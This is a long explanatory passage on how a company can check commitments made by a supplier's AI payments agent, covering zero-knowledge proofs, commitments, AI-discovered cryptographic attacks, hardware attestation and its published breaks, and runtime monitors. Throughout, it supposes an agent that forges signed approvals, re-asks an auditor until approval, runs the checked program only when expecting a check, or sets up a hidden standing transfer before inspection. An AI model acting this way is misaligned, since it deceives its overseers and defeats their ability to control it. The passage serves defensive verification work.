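Two agents can't read each other's code if their owners keep it secret. A supplier may treat its model's weights as a trade secret, and the data the model works on may be confidential. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

The classic example is about colouring a graph. The prover claims that it can give every point one of three colours so that no edge (a line between two points) joins points of the same colour. It could prove this by sending the colouring. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, who also devised the test for telling two graphs apart, found a way to prove it while keeping the colouring secret:

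1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, so all the red points might become blue, for example.
2. It sends a cryptographic commitment to each point's colour, a sealed value that it can't change and the verifier can't read.
3. The verifier picks an edge at random.
4. The prover opens the two sealed values at the ends of that edge, and she checks that the colours differ.

The prover and verifier repeat all four steps many times. If no valid colouring exists, at least one edge is wrong in every round, whatever the prover seals. In a graph with 100 edges, the verifier picks a wrong edge with probability at least 1/100 per round, so a cheating prover goes undetected for 1,000 rounds with probability at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. An honest prover always passes, and the verifier sees only two different random colours in each round. If the prover didn't swap the colours afresh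 in every round, the verifier could piece the colouring together from several rounds.

A standard translation turns any claim in NP into a claim about colouring a graph, so the method works for every claim that has a short certificate.

### What it means to learn nothing

Cryptographers define "without revealing anything else" using a simulator, an efficient program that produces conversations that look just like real ones without being given the secret. A protocol is zero-knowledge if such a program exists. The verifier could run it herself, so she learns nothing from a real conversation that she couldn't have worked out without the prover.

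In the colouring protocol, the simulator guesses which edge the verifier will pick. It seals two different random colours at the ends of that edge and arbitrary colours everywhere else. If she picks that edge, the simulator opens the two values. If she picks another, it resets her to the start of the round and tries again. With 100 edges, each round takes about 100 attempts. The finished conversation looks real as long as nobody can read the unopened values.

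A verifier might break the rules to extract information, for example by choosing edges based on a pattern in the sealed values. The definition Chiesa and colleagues use covers this by requiring the simulator to work with any efficient verifier, honest or not. The simulator may run the verifier as a program and rewind it.

A cheating prover can't do the same to a real verifier because it can't rewind her. But if the company ran its checking program on the supplier's machines, the supplier could rewind the program until it picked an edge that passed the check, and so appear to prove any claim.

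### Proofs about a secret model

A supplier can publish a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights and later prove claims about the sealed model, such as:

- this output is what the sealed model computes from this input;
- the sealed model answered 990 of these 1,000 test questions correctly.

The company learns that the claim is true without seeing the weights. This protects it against a provider that shows auditors an unbiased model but uses a biased one for its customers, which *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) calls fairwashing. If every output comes with a proof that it was produced with the same sealed weights the auditors tested, the provider can't switch models unnoticed.

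Both claims are about particular inputs. A model could pass all 1,000 tests, with a valid proof that it did, and still make a large unsigned payment when it receives an invoice that nobody tested. The company should choose the test questions after the supplier has sealed the weights, since otherwise the supplier could train the model on the answers.

These proofs don't cover computations that the supplier leaves out. Commitment (d) is to keep no copy of customer data. The supplier could prove that one program erased its copy and leave out another program that kept one.

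Zero knowledge can be combined with the formal proofs that engineers write about small programs. Suppose the payment gate's code were secret. A machine-checkable proof that the sealed code never lets through a large unsigned payment is a short certificate, so the supplier can prove in zero knowledge that it has one. The company would then know that the rule holds for every possible request, without seeing the code. But the supplier needs a formal proof first, and nobody has one for the behaviour of a large neural network.

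### What the proofs cost

According to Anchuri and colleagues, general-purpose cryptographic proofs typically take at least 1,000 times as much work as the computation itself. They cite zkLLM, a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with up to 13 billion parameters. If the payments agent made 200 decisions a day and each needed one such proof, the supplier would need 50 hours of proving time a day, which would take at least three machines. Leading models are much larger, and an agent may run its model many times to make one decision.

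The company could save money by having the supplier seal all its results, then picking a few at random and asking for proofs of only those. Like other spot checks, this could miss a single bad payment.

Proof systems are getting faster. *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (Ivezic, 2026) describes Flock, a prototype from June 2026 that can prove 82,100 steps of a standard hash function per second on one processor core. Proving the steps takes less than 250 times as much computation as running them. Flock only handles large batches of one fixed calculation, so its speed doesn't carry over directly to language models.

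Anchuri and colleagues propose a method that needs much less computation because it checks only a sample of the model's calculations. A neural network is made of layers of neurons, and each neuron calculates a number from the numbers in the layer before. The server seals all the numbers from one run. The client picks an output neuron at random and has the server open that neuron's number and the numbers that feed into it. The client checks the arithmetic using the agreed model's weights, then does the same for one of the neurons that fed into the first, and so on back to the input.

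The client follows a path because checking isolated neurons works badly. When Anchuri and colleagues tested such checks, the numbers from a different model usually fit the agreed weights until the later layers, so a check of a random neuron in an early layer would probably pass.

Following a path cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but the guarantee is weaker. The method is designed to detect a server that has used a substantially different model. Several natural attempts at other kinds of cheating failed in experiments with an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, but a cleverer attack might succeed. The method also isn't zero-knowledge, because the client sees some of the numbers inside the model. Anchuri and colleagues recommend it when clients make many queries or when a server is penalized if caught. It is less suitable for an agent that would gain enough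 from cheating once to disappear afterwards.

### When the claim depends on somebody's judgement

Chiesa and colleagues ask whether zero knowledge still works when checking a claim requires an oracle, such as a person or a laboratory. In one example, an employer wants to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights. An AI system has drafted an assessment from the employee's medical records, which the employee doesn't want the employer to see. Only a physician can judge whether the records support the assessment.

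They proved no protocol can do this for every oracle. The earlier impossibility result by Barbara and colleagues was about verifiers who want to save work, but this one holds even if the verifier has time to do far more work than the original computation.

The proof uses an imaginary table, explained with the example of a company that has designed a secret drug molecule. Each of the 2^*m* rows stands for a molecule described by *m* bits, and each of the *m* columns stands for a laboratory test. Every entry is a random bit, with 0 for a pass. Anyone can ask the laboratory for an entry, but only by submitting the molecule. The prover claims that some molecule passes every test.

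Any given row is all zeros with probability 2^−*m*. There are 2^*m* rows, so there is about a 37% chance that none of them is all zeros and the claim is false. In that case a cheating prover can pick a random row, pretend that all its entries are 0, and run the honest prover's program on it. The verifier then receives exactly the messages she would receive if the row really were all zeros. She must accept if it is and reject if it isn't, but the laboratory's answers differ only in that row. To tell the two cases apart she has to ask the laboratory about that row, which requires knowing which molecule it is. So any protocol that reliably catches the cheat must also reveal an honest prover's secret to her.

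The theorem also rules out a weaker kind of privacy, in which the verifier may learn part of the secret but can't recover all of it or find another molecule that would work.

Adding a second agent doesn't help here, although debate does avoid the limit on saving work. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can send it to the verifier. If only the honest debater knows it, the opponent and the verifier together act as a single verifier, so the theorem applies to them.

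Despite the theorem, an auditor may be able to answer some useful questions privately when the answers reveal little. For example, it may be able to check whether a firm that bid for a contract has clear ownership without seeing the price the firm offered. But no single protocol can work for every question the auditor might have to answer.

### Signed answers

The verifier in the table argument has to question the laboratory because she can't otherwise tell a real answer from an invented one. Chiesa and colleagues solve this problem by having the oracle digitally sign each question and answer. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key.

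The prover queries the oracle and records the signed answers. It then proves in zero knowledge that it has secret data and a record for which the check succeeds and every signature is valid. This is an ordinary NP claim because checking a signature doesn't require querying the oracle. The verifier doesn't see the data or the queries, and she does much less work than the full check would take. The method requires neither a robust computation nor an honest opponent.

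She has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to protect the key. The signer also sees the questions, so the physician in the example would still see the medical records. A digital oracle such as a database could run on trusted hardware that signs its answers.

If an auditor sometimes changes her mind, the agent could ask her the same question until she approves, then use only the signed approval. To prevent this, she would have to record the questions she has answered and refuse to answer any of them twice.

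### Sealing against an unlimited opponent

Signed answers are secure only if the prover can't forge signatures. The colouring protocol also depends on cryptography, because the prover mustn't be able to change a sealed colour after learning which edge the verifier picked. The kind of cryptographic commitment determines whether the protocol is a proof or only an argument.

No cryptographic commitment can be both unconditionally binding, meaning that no prover could ever change it, and unconditionally hiding, meaning that no verifier could ever read it. Suppose the prover seals a single bit and both sides have unlimited computing power. If the sealed value could have come from either a 0 or a 1, the prover can search for a way to open it as whichever it prefers. If only one of the two bits could have produced it, the verifier can find out which by trying every way of sealing each bit.

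With an unconditionally binding commitment, the colouring protocol is a proof, but someone with enough computing power could read the secret. With an unconditionally hiding one the secret is safe forever, but the protocol is only an argument, and a sufficiently capable prover could cheat. (Questioning two provers that can't communicate avoids the choice, which is why Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced them in 1988.)

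A company that fears its supplier's agent should prefer unconditionally binding commitments, because the agent might break the cryptography. The supplier may object because this choice puts its secret at risk, and the risk lasts much longer. A cheating prover must break the commitment before it sends its answer, but anyone who records the conversation can spend decades trying to uncover the secret.

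An unconditionally binding commitment also has to be at least as long as what it seals. A 256-bit hash has 2^256 possible values, far fewer than the number of possible models with seven billion weights, so many models share each hash. The hash binds the supplier only because nobody knows how to find two models with the same hash. Sealing seven billion two-byte weights with unconditional binding would take a commitment of at least 14 gigabytes, so short proofs about large models are arguments.

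### What AI has done to cryptography so far

Nobody has proved that any of these cryptographic assumptions is true. A proof would also show that P and NP differ. People rely on the assumptions because experts have tried for years to break them and failed, but that is weaker evidence that a prover much better at mathematics would also fail.

According to Ivezic, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard. For two keys of a small challenge version, the attack took a few hours on one server and produced everything needed to sign as the keys' owners. For a larger version, HAWK-512, it cut the estimated work from 2^150 operations to at most 2^108, which is about four trillion times less but still too much to carry out. The research cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. If the auditor had signed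 her answers with a weak enough scheme, the agent could have forged her approvals.

The most famous result of the autumn was less of a threat. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, with an algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time for a formula with *n* variables as

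$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than *n*. Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on the hypothesis remain true in a slightly weaker form if an older conjecture from 1990 holds.

The algorithm is no use on any formula that could exist. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a formula must be before the new method beats the best old ones. For a counting version of the problem with as many clauses as variables, the formula would need about 2^420 clauses, even after improvements to the algorithm. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. For 3-SAT in general, he estimates that the formula would need about 2^8,600,000,000 variables.

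A few days later, researchers in Bochum used the refutation to attack elliptic curves, which many digital signatures depend on. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. The signer chooses a secret number *k*, adds a public point to itself *k* times, and publishes the result. Anyone who can work out *k* from that result, which is called the discrete logarithm problem, can forge the signer's signature. A Slovak-language news item by kjfriedo, *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, gives the expected running time for a curve with *b*-bit numbers as

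$$2^{O(b/(\log b)^{1/4})}$$

For P-256, a widely used curve with *b* = 256, the best general methods before this needed about 2^128 operations. With logarithms to base 2, the new fraction is about 152, so whether the algorithm saves any work at this size depends on the constant left out of the O notation. The preprint doesn't estimate how much work the algorithm would take for P-256, and nobody has publicly recovered a key.

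There may be a more practical, unpublished attack. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to newer cryptography faster, partly because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some systems now in use. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the algorithms the NSA told operators to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already recommended the alternatives. US officials say there is no immediate and widespread threat.

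Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, reports an unconfirmed rumour that breaking a 256-bit curve now takes about 2^85 operations. He estimates that this might use $100 million worth of energy. A thief after one company's payments wouldn't spend that, but a government might for a more valuable target.

Other parts of cryptography have held up better. Ivezic reports that the same Anthropic research improved attacks on the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon by less than a factor of ten. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) notes that the NSA still accepts RSA, an older system whose security probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, which suggests that AI hasn't made progress on factoring. Another Anthropic result shows that one family of quantum-resistant systems, based on structured lattices, is weaker than similar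 systems based on unstructured lattices, but SMBlog notes that exploiting this would take a quantum computer larger than the universe.

Ivezic thinks the cryptographic designs to worry about are young ones for which experts can't agree how much work an attack would take. He doesn't think AI mainly threatens designs with a lot of algebraic structure, since Poseidon has plenty and the attack on it barely improved. Poseidon is, however, one of the young designs he worries about. The Ethereum Foundation announced up to about $1.36 million in prizes and grants for finding its weaknesses. Nobody broke a recommended version, but estimates of how much work an attack would take kept changing. In August 2026 one of the foundation's researchers announced that the foundation was replacing Poseidon in its plans with a conventional hash function, because proof systems had become fast enough to use one.

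All these discoveries became known because the people who made them published them or told a government. A prover that found such an attack by itself would have no reason to do either. Its forged proofs would pass all the same checks as valid ones, so the verifier wouldn't see anything wrong.

### Proofs without a conversation

Many practical systems use the Fiat–Shamir method, which needs no live verifier. The prover replaces the verifier's random choices with a hash of everything it has sent so far, and anyone can check the finished proof later. The method gives a cheating prover two advantages.

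A prover working alone can keep trying to forge a proof and publish only the attempt that succeeds, whereas a live verifier would notice the failures. In the colouring example, a cheat escapes detection for 1,000 rounds about once in 23,000 attempts. The proof needs about 8,800 rounds to raise the average number of attempts to 2^128.

The challenges are also predictable to anyone who can compute the hash. In sum-check, a prover that knew the verifier would draw 37 could choose a false line that gave the right value at 37. Designers hoped that a good hash function would behave enough like fresh random numbers to prevent this. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that it can fail to do so in a standard protocol of the kind that Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced. Whatever hash function the protocol uses, a prover can design a program that computes that hash, then convince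 the verifier of a false claim about what the program does.

The attack works only if the prover chooses the program. A supplier that writes both the agent and the proof can do this, so the company should either choose the program itself or send its own random numbers.

Ordinary mistakes are also common. Ivezic reports that in March 2026 the firm OtterSec found the same Fiat–Shamir flaw in six systems for proving the results of programs. In this kind of flaw, the hash leaves out some of the prover's values, so the prover can choose them after seeing the challenges.

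### Which methods survive a stronger prover?

The table groups the methods by what a dishonest prover would have to do to pass off a false claim.

| What the method relies on | Methods | What a cheating prover would need |
|---|---|---|
| No cryptography | Sum-check, Shamir's protocol, doubly efficient proofs, spot checks without cryptographic commitments, rewinding, debate, machine-checked proofs about a program | To predict the verifier's random choices, keep a memory she can't rewind, win over the honest debater, or exploit a bug in the checker |
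| Unconditionally binding commitments | The colouring protocol, with long sealed values | To predict the verifier's random choices |
| A hash function | Short commitments to a model, refereed delegation with fingerprints, sampled checks of a model's calculations | To find two inputs with the same hash |
| Digital signatures | Signed answers from an auditor or laboratory | To recover the signer's key or forge a signature without it |
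| Learning with errors | Mahadev's protocol for quantum computers | To solve systems of linear equations with small random errors |
| A hash in place of the verifier's choices | Proofs that anyone can check later | To find a lucky proof by trying repeatedly, or to choose a program that exploits the hash |

The methods that use no cryptography give the least privacy. If the company needs both privacy and short proofs, it can ask for two proofs of the same claim, each based on a different assumption, so that the agent has to break both assumptions to forge a false claim.

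Even the methods in the top row can depend on cryptography in practice. Computers usually generate random numbers by running a cryptographic program on a short secret seed, and a prover that could break the program might predict the numbers. The company can avoid this by using a physical source of randomness.

Commitment (a), never to pay out over £10,000 without a human signature, has a similar weakness. The proof about the payment gate uses no cryptography, but the gate must check whether a human has signed. If the signature is digital and the agent can forge it, the agent can pay itself £50,000 while the gate works as its proof guarantees. For the largest payments, the company could have the bank phone the person named in the signature to confirm it.

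## How does the verifier know that the checked program is the one that runs?

A proof about the payment gate doesn't show that the supplier is running that gate or will keep running it. If the gate runs on the supplier's machines, the company can't look inside them, and any program can send a message that identifies it as the gate.

Remote attestation relies on the hardware instead. A chip uses a secret key to sign a report that identifies the software it has loaded, and the company checks the signature from a distance.

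### How a chip reports what it has loaded

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the general design for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. For the payment gate it works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, code fixed in the chip computes a hash of the next program before running it. That program is usually a bootloader, which hashes the operating system, which in turn hashes the gate.
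3. The company sends a random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes and the random number.
5. The company checks the certificate, the signature and the number, then compares the hashes with the values it expects.

Because each program hashes the next one before starting it, a tampered program never gets to report its own hash. Many chips combine the hashes into a single value, using the rule

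$$h_i = H\bigl(h_{i-1}\,\|\,H(c_i)\bigr)$$

where *c*ᵢ is the *i*-th program loaded, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Software can add to this chain but can't reset it without restarting the machine. A tampered bootloader therefore changes the final value, and nothing that loads later can change it back.

The random number stops the supplier from recording a report in January and sending it again in March, but it shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the chip may have computed the hashes long before it signed them, and that the machine's state can change immediately after the signing.

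The processors in large data centres use variations of this design. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX each protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. They encrypt its memory so that even the server's operator can't read it. On AMD's chips, a separate security processor signs the reports, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The signing key depends partly on the version of the chip's firmware, so that a chip with old firmware can't pass for an updated one.

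Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs, the processors that run most large models, sign reports about their firmware and settings. These reports don't identify the model, so other software has to hash its weights. The company also has to check a report from each chip.

### What the company learns about the gate

From a valid report about the payment gate, the company learns that:

- a genuine chip signed the report after the company sent its random number;
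- the chip had loaded software with the expected hash.

The report leaves several things open:

- whether that software keeps commitment (a), never to pay out over £10,000 without a human signature;
- whether an attacker has taken control of the gate since it loaded, for example through a bug in the operating system;
- whether the gate's saved records are up to date;
- whether money can leave by another route, or someone has forged a signature that the gate accepts;
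- who has physical access to the machine.

The proof about the gate settles the first of these only if it covers the software with that hash. Engineers usually prove things about source code, while the chip hashes a finished image that also contains an operating system. The company can connect the two by building the image from the proved source and checking that the hash matches. This works only if the build process produces identical output every time. The verifier must also trust the operating system, so even if the proof about the gate fits on one page, the gate may depend on millions of lines of code that nobody has proved correct.

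The gate needs its saved list of past payments to refuse repeated requests. If the supplier restores an old copy of that list, the gate may pay a £50,000 request again, even though the gate's code and hash haven't changed. The bank can prevent the second payment by keeping its own list.

The supplier might also run the right program only when it expects a check. The company could ask for reports at random times, but if the supplier ran a different program for one hour in the year, ten checks a day would have about a 34% chance of catching it.

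Tying every payment to a report would be better. When the gate starts, it generates a pair of keys, keeps the secret one in its protected memory and puts the public one in its report. The bank accepts only payments signed with the secret key, so a replacement program can't send any. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar use for power grids and chemical plants, where equipment would accept commands only from devices that pass attestation.

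### Reports about AI models

A supplier can use attestation to let outsiders test a model without seeing its weights. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol for a supplier and an auditor who don't trust each other:

1. A protected machine starts from a published software image, generates a key pair and reports its public key.
2. The supplier encrypts its model so that only this machine can read it, and the auditor does the same with the test questions.
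3. The machine runs the test, then signs a report linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score. The report goes into a public log.
4. When a customer uses the model later, a protected machine checks that the model has the same hash. It then signs a report linking each reply to the model and its score.

The supplier never sees the test questions, so it can't train the model on them. The customer knows that each reply came from the model the auditor tested.

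Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on Amazon's cloud. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU. Much of the difference came from using an ordinary processor, which cost $2.61 even without protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use, which would still be far cheaper than general-purpose cryptographic proofs.

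The compressed model answered 51.4% of a standard set of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. Compression may not explain the whole gap, but the result shows why the company should ask which version the auditor tested. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, a protected machine can compress the model and sign a report that the compressed version came from the original, but that report doesn't show that the two behave alike.

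Companies already sell and use this technology. Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all promoting protected computing for AI by 2024, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. Meta uses it in Private Processing for WhatsApp. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a flaw that affects this system and others. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a client could check a genuine server and then unknowingly send its data to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none prevented this.

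Governments could use similar reports to check agreements that limit AI training. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to account for them with records of its training runs. The inspectors would need a register of chips, since they can't sample a chip they don't know about. The chips would also have to resist tampering by their owner, which might be a government with its own laboratories and years to work on them.

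### What attackers have done to the hardware

Researchers have defeated these protections with cheap equipment and physical access. KU Leuven announced the attack Battering RAM in September 2025. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two more that autumn, which SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, followed in September 2026. (SGX is an older Intel system that protects single programs.)

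| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What it compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited access to the server's motherboard | Under €50 | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory |
| WireTap | Physical access | Under $1,000 | The key that signs Intel SGX reports, on servers with the older memory |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | The keys behind SGX and TDX reports, on fully updated machines, and secret keys inside a protected AMD virtual machine |
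| DDRop | One brief visit and control of the server's software | $159 in parts | Protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD servers, and the contents of TDX reports |

Stealing an attestation key does more damage than reading one machine's memory. With a stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could sign valid-looking reports about programs that had no protection. They could also pass off an Nvidia report from another computer as their own. A supplier that did this could send the company a valid-looking report about the payment gate while running any other program. The signed answers that Chiesa and colleagues propose would have the same weakness if they came from trusted hardware, because anyone with the hardware's signing key could invent answers.

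The manufacturers don't promise protection against such attacks. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but the TEE.fail and DDRop attacks both work against TDX.

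Some attacks published in 2026 didn't require tampering with the memory hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret from which AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips derive their signing keys. An attacker with that secret could make a machine appear to a verifier to have updates it didn't have.

In November, researchers at ETH Zurich published *Mior* (2026), which describes another attack that they call software-only. The attacker must control the server's start-up firmware, its virtual machine manager, and an attached device such as a graphics card. According to The Hacker News, the researchers made a malicious virtual machine produce reports that described a harmless one. They tested a single recent AMD chip. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August and planned to send server makers a further update in December.

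An outsider would struggle to get the access these attacks need. A supplier that runs its own servers already has it, and the supplier is the party the company is trying to check. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from particular chips known to be in secure places, or checking that the machine is in a trusted data centre. The company then has to trust whoever runs the data centre.

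The payment gate is a small program, so the company or its bank can simply run it on its own computer. The supplier is unlikely to hand over a large secret model, so attestation is more useful for checking the model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware. A forger would then have to break every manufacturer's hardware to fool a customer who insists on all the reports, but breaking any one could expose the model and the test questions.

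### Checking a device by its speed

Engineers have also tried to identify a device's software without relying on a secret key in its chip. In software-based attestation, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the device must quickly return a checksum of its whole memory, read in an order set by the challenge. If someone has altered the program, the device needs extra time to work out what the original memory would have contained.

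Suppose the honest checksum program reads 100 million memory locations and needs 10 processor steps for each. At 100 million steps a second, it finishes in 10 seconds. A cheating program needs an eleventh step for each location to check whether it has altered that location, so it takes 11 seconds. The verifier sets the limit at 10.5 seconds, so it rejects the cheating program.

This works only if no program can compute the checksum in fewer than 10 steps per location. If the agent finds one that takes 9, its cheating version takes 10 and finishes on time. Nobody has a general method for proving that a real processor couldn't do such a task faster, so the verifier relies on her engineers' failure to find a faster program, and a more capable agent may find one. In sum-check, by contrast, the limit on the chance of accepting a false claim is the same however clever the prover is.

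The verifier must also know exactly what hardware she is timing and prevent it from getting help from other machines. The method suits a small sensor with one slow processor fairly well. A server could forward the challenge to a faster machine, and its own response time may vary by more than the extra time cheating would take.

### Proving that a device has erased its memory

A verifier who knows how much memory a device has can make the device prove that it has erased everything. She sends enough random data to fill the memory and asks for it back once the last bit has arrived. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it had no room for anything else.

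Suppose the memory holds *n* bits and the device secretly keeps *s* bits of old data. It has *n* − *s* bits left, which can take only 2^(*n*−*s*) different values, while there are 2^*n* equally likely strings that the verifier might have sent. Its chance of returning the right one is therefore

$$\Pr[\text{success}]\le\frac{2^{\,n-s}}{2^{\,n}}=2^{-s}$$

If it keeps even 100 bits, that chance is less than one in 10^30. Neither intelligence nor speed helps, and the method needs no cryptographic assumption. (The device needs a small program to receive and return the data, which can sit in memory that nobody can rewrite.)

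The test works only if the device has no hidden memory and can't send the data elsewhere during the test. If it can reach another server, it can store the verifier's data there and keep the old data where it is. The test is also slow, since filling a one-terabyte disk over a one-gigabit connection takes more than two hours, and sending the data back takes as long again. The device could instead send back a keyed checksum of its memory, which would be much shorter, but then the verifier would have to rely on cryptography.

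Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed this kind of proof in 2010 as a way to update simple devices safely. After the erasure, no old software remains to interfere with the new program that the verifier installs. The company could use the proof on a server that held customer data, to help check the commitment to keep no copy afterwards (d). The proof would show that this server no longer holds the data, although another copy could exist elsewhere.

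### Updates, learning and successors

An attestation report describes what a machine loaded, and possibly what its software has hashed since. During a year of service, the agent may learn from its work, receive updates or build a successor. The table shows which of these changes a new report would reveal.

| Change | Does the report reveal it? | What the company would need next |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier installs a new version of the gate | Yes, the hash changes | A proof about the new version |
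| The supplier loads retrained weights | Yes, if the software hashes the weights | A new audit |
| The agent changes its own weights while running | Only if the software hashes each change | A new audit |
| The agent saves notes that affect its later decisions | Only if the software hashes the notes | Somebody to read the notes |
| The agent builds a successor on another machine | No | Limits on what the successor can reach |

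Software can record each change by adding it to the same kind of chain that the chip uses at start-up. The company could then confirm that today's model came from the audited one through a known series of updates. But a hash changes completely whether an update corrects one spelling mistake or replaces the whole model, so it does not show how much the behaviour has changed. If an agent learns every day, the company must either repeat its audit every day or accept a model that nobody has tested in its present form.

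For small programs like the gate, the company can avoid starting again with every update by attesting a loader, a program that installs a new version of the gate only if it comes with a valid proof of commitment (a). The loader's hash stays the same when the gate changes, and its proof checker does the work an engineer would otherwise have to repeat. The loader must refuse to replace its own checker, since a new one might accept false proofs.

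No such loader exists for the agent itself, because nobody can write the proof that the loader would have to check. The company can still control what a successor can do. If the bank accepts payments only from the attested gate, a successor on an unknown machine has to send its requests through the gate like any other program.

That doesn't undo what the earlier agent did before the handover. Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that an agent could make itself easy to inspect after secretly changing something in its surroundings, and that checking for such changes would take considerable resources. If the company adds the gate halfway through the year, the agent could already have set up a monthly transfer to an account it controls. The gate would produce valid reports every day while the bank kept making the transfer, so the company should also ask the bank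 for a list of standing instructions.

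## What can be checked only while the commitment is being kept?

Attestation can show the company which software has loaded, but nobody can prove how a large neural network will behave over a whole year. So the company has to watch much of what the agent does as it works. The form of the commitment determines whether watching can reveal a breach.

### Why no log can refute "eventually"

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. (A program that stops repeats its last state forever.) A property P is the set of runs that it allows. P is a safety property if every run σ that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which no continuation β can repair the damage:

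$$\sigma\notin P\ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall\beta:\ \sigma_i\beta\notin P$$

Here σᵢ is the first *i* states of the run. P is a liveness property if every finite record α can still turn out well:

$$\forall\alpha\ \exists\beta:\ \alpha\beta\in P$$

Commitment (a), never to pay out over £10,000 without a human signature, fits the first definition because even a refund the next day doesn't undo the breach. Commitment (b), to answer every complaint eventually, fits the second because a late answer still keeps it.

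Many commitments combine a safety property with a liveness property, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one of each. Suppose the agent promises to keep a customer's account open until it has answered her complaint. An auditor can catch the agent closing the account before it has answered, but can never show that it won't answer, because the promise sets no deadline.

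An engineer can sometimes prove a liveness property in advance, even though no log could show that it was violated. The usual method is to find a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever. For example, if a program always takes the oldest complaint next and finishes each one it starts, the number of complaints ahead of any customer falls until her turn comes.

For an agent that nobody can analyse this way, the company can add a deadline. "Answer every complaint within 30 days" is a safety property, because a record that reaches day 31 without an answer shows a breach. But the deadline changes the promise, because a careful answer on day 31 now counts as a breach even though an empty answer on day 29 does not.

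### What a monitor can stop

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. If the record so far is unacceptable, such a monitor has to stop the program even though a later step might have put things right, because that step might never come. Schneider concluded that these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

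Monitors can't enforce all deadlines either. If a complaint is still unanswered at the end of day 30, a monitor can detect that, but it can't stop time from passing, and stopping the agent only guarantees that it won't answer. The monitor could enforce a limit counted in the agent's own steps, such as an answer within 1,000 actions, by halting the agent at the limit, but the customer still wouldn't get an answer. Schneider gives a similar example of a seller that has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until it has provided the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

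A monitor that can take actions, like the small program that forwards old complaints to staff, can do more. Any monitor, including the payment gate, works only if the agent can't get round it or tamper with it. Monitors are also easy to combine, since the company can run several side by side to enforce all their rules.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The company could apply this rule to customer files, but the rule would also block harmless messages, such as replies to customers. The company wants to forbid only messages that reveal the data. A monitor can't enforce exactly that, because whether a message reveals the data depends on what the agent would have sent if the data had been different.

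### Commitments about more than one run

Equal treatment raises the same difficulty. Suppose the agent promises to ignore the nationality of a bidder's owners and then rejects a bid from a Polish-owned firm. The record of that decision can't show a breach, since the agent might have rejected the same bid whatever the owners' nationality. But if the company reruns the decision with only the nationality changed and the agent accepts the bid, the two records prove that the agent broke its promise.

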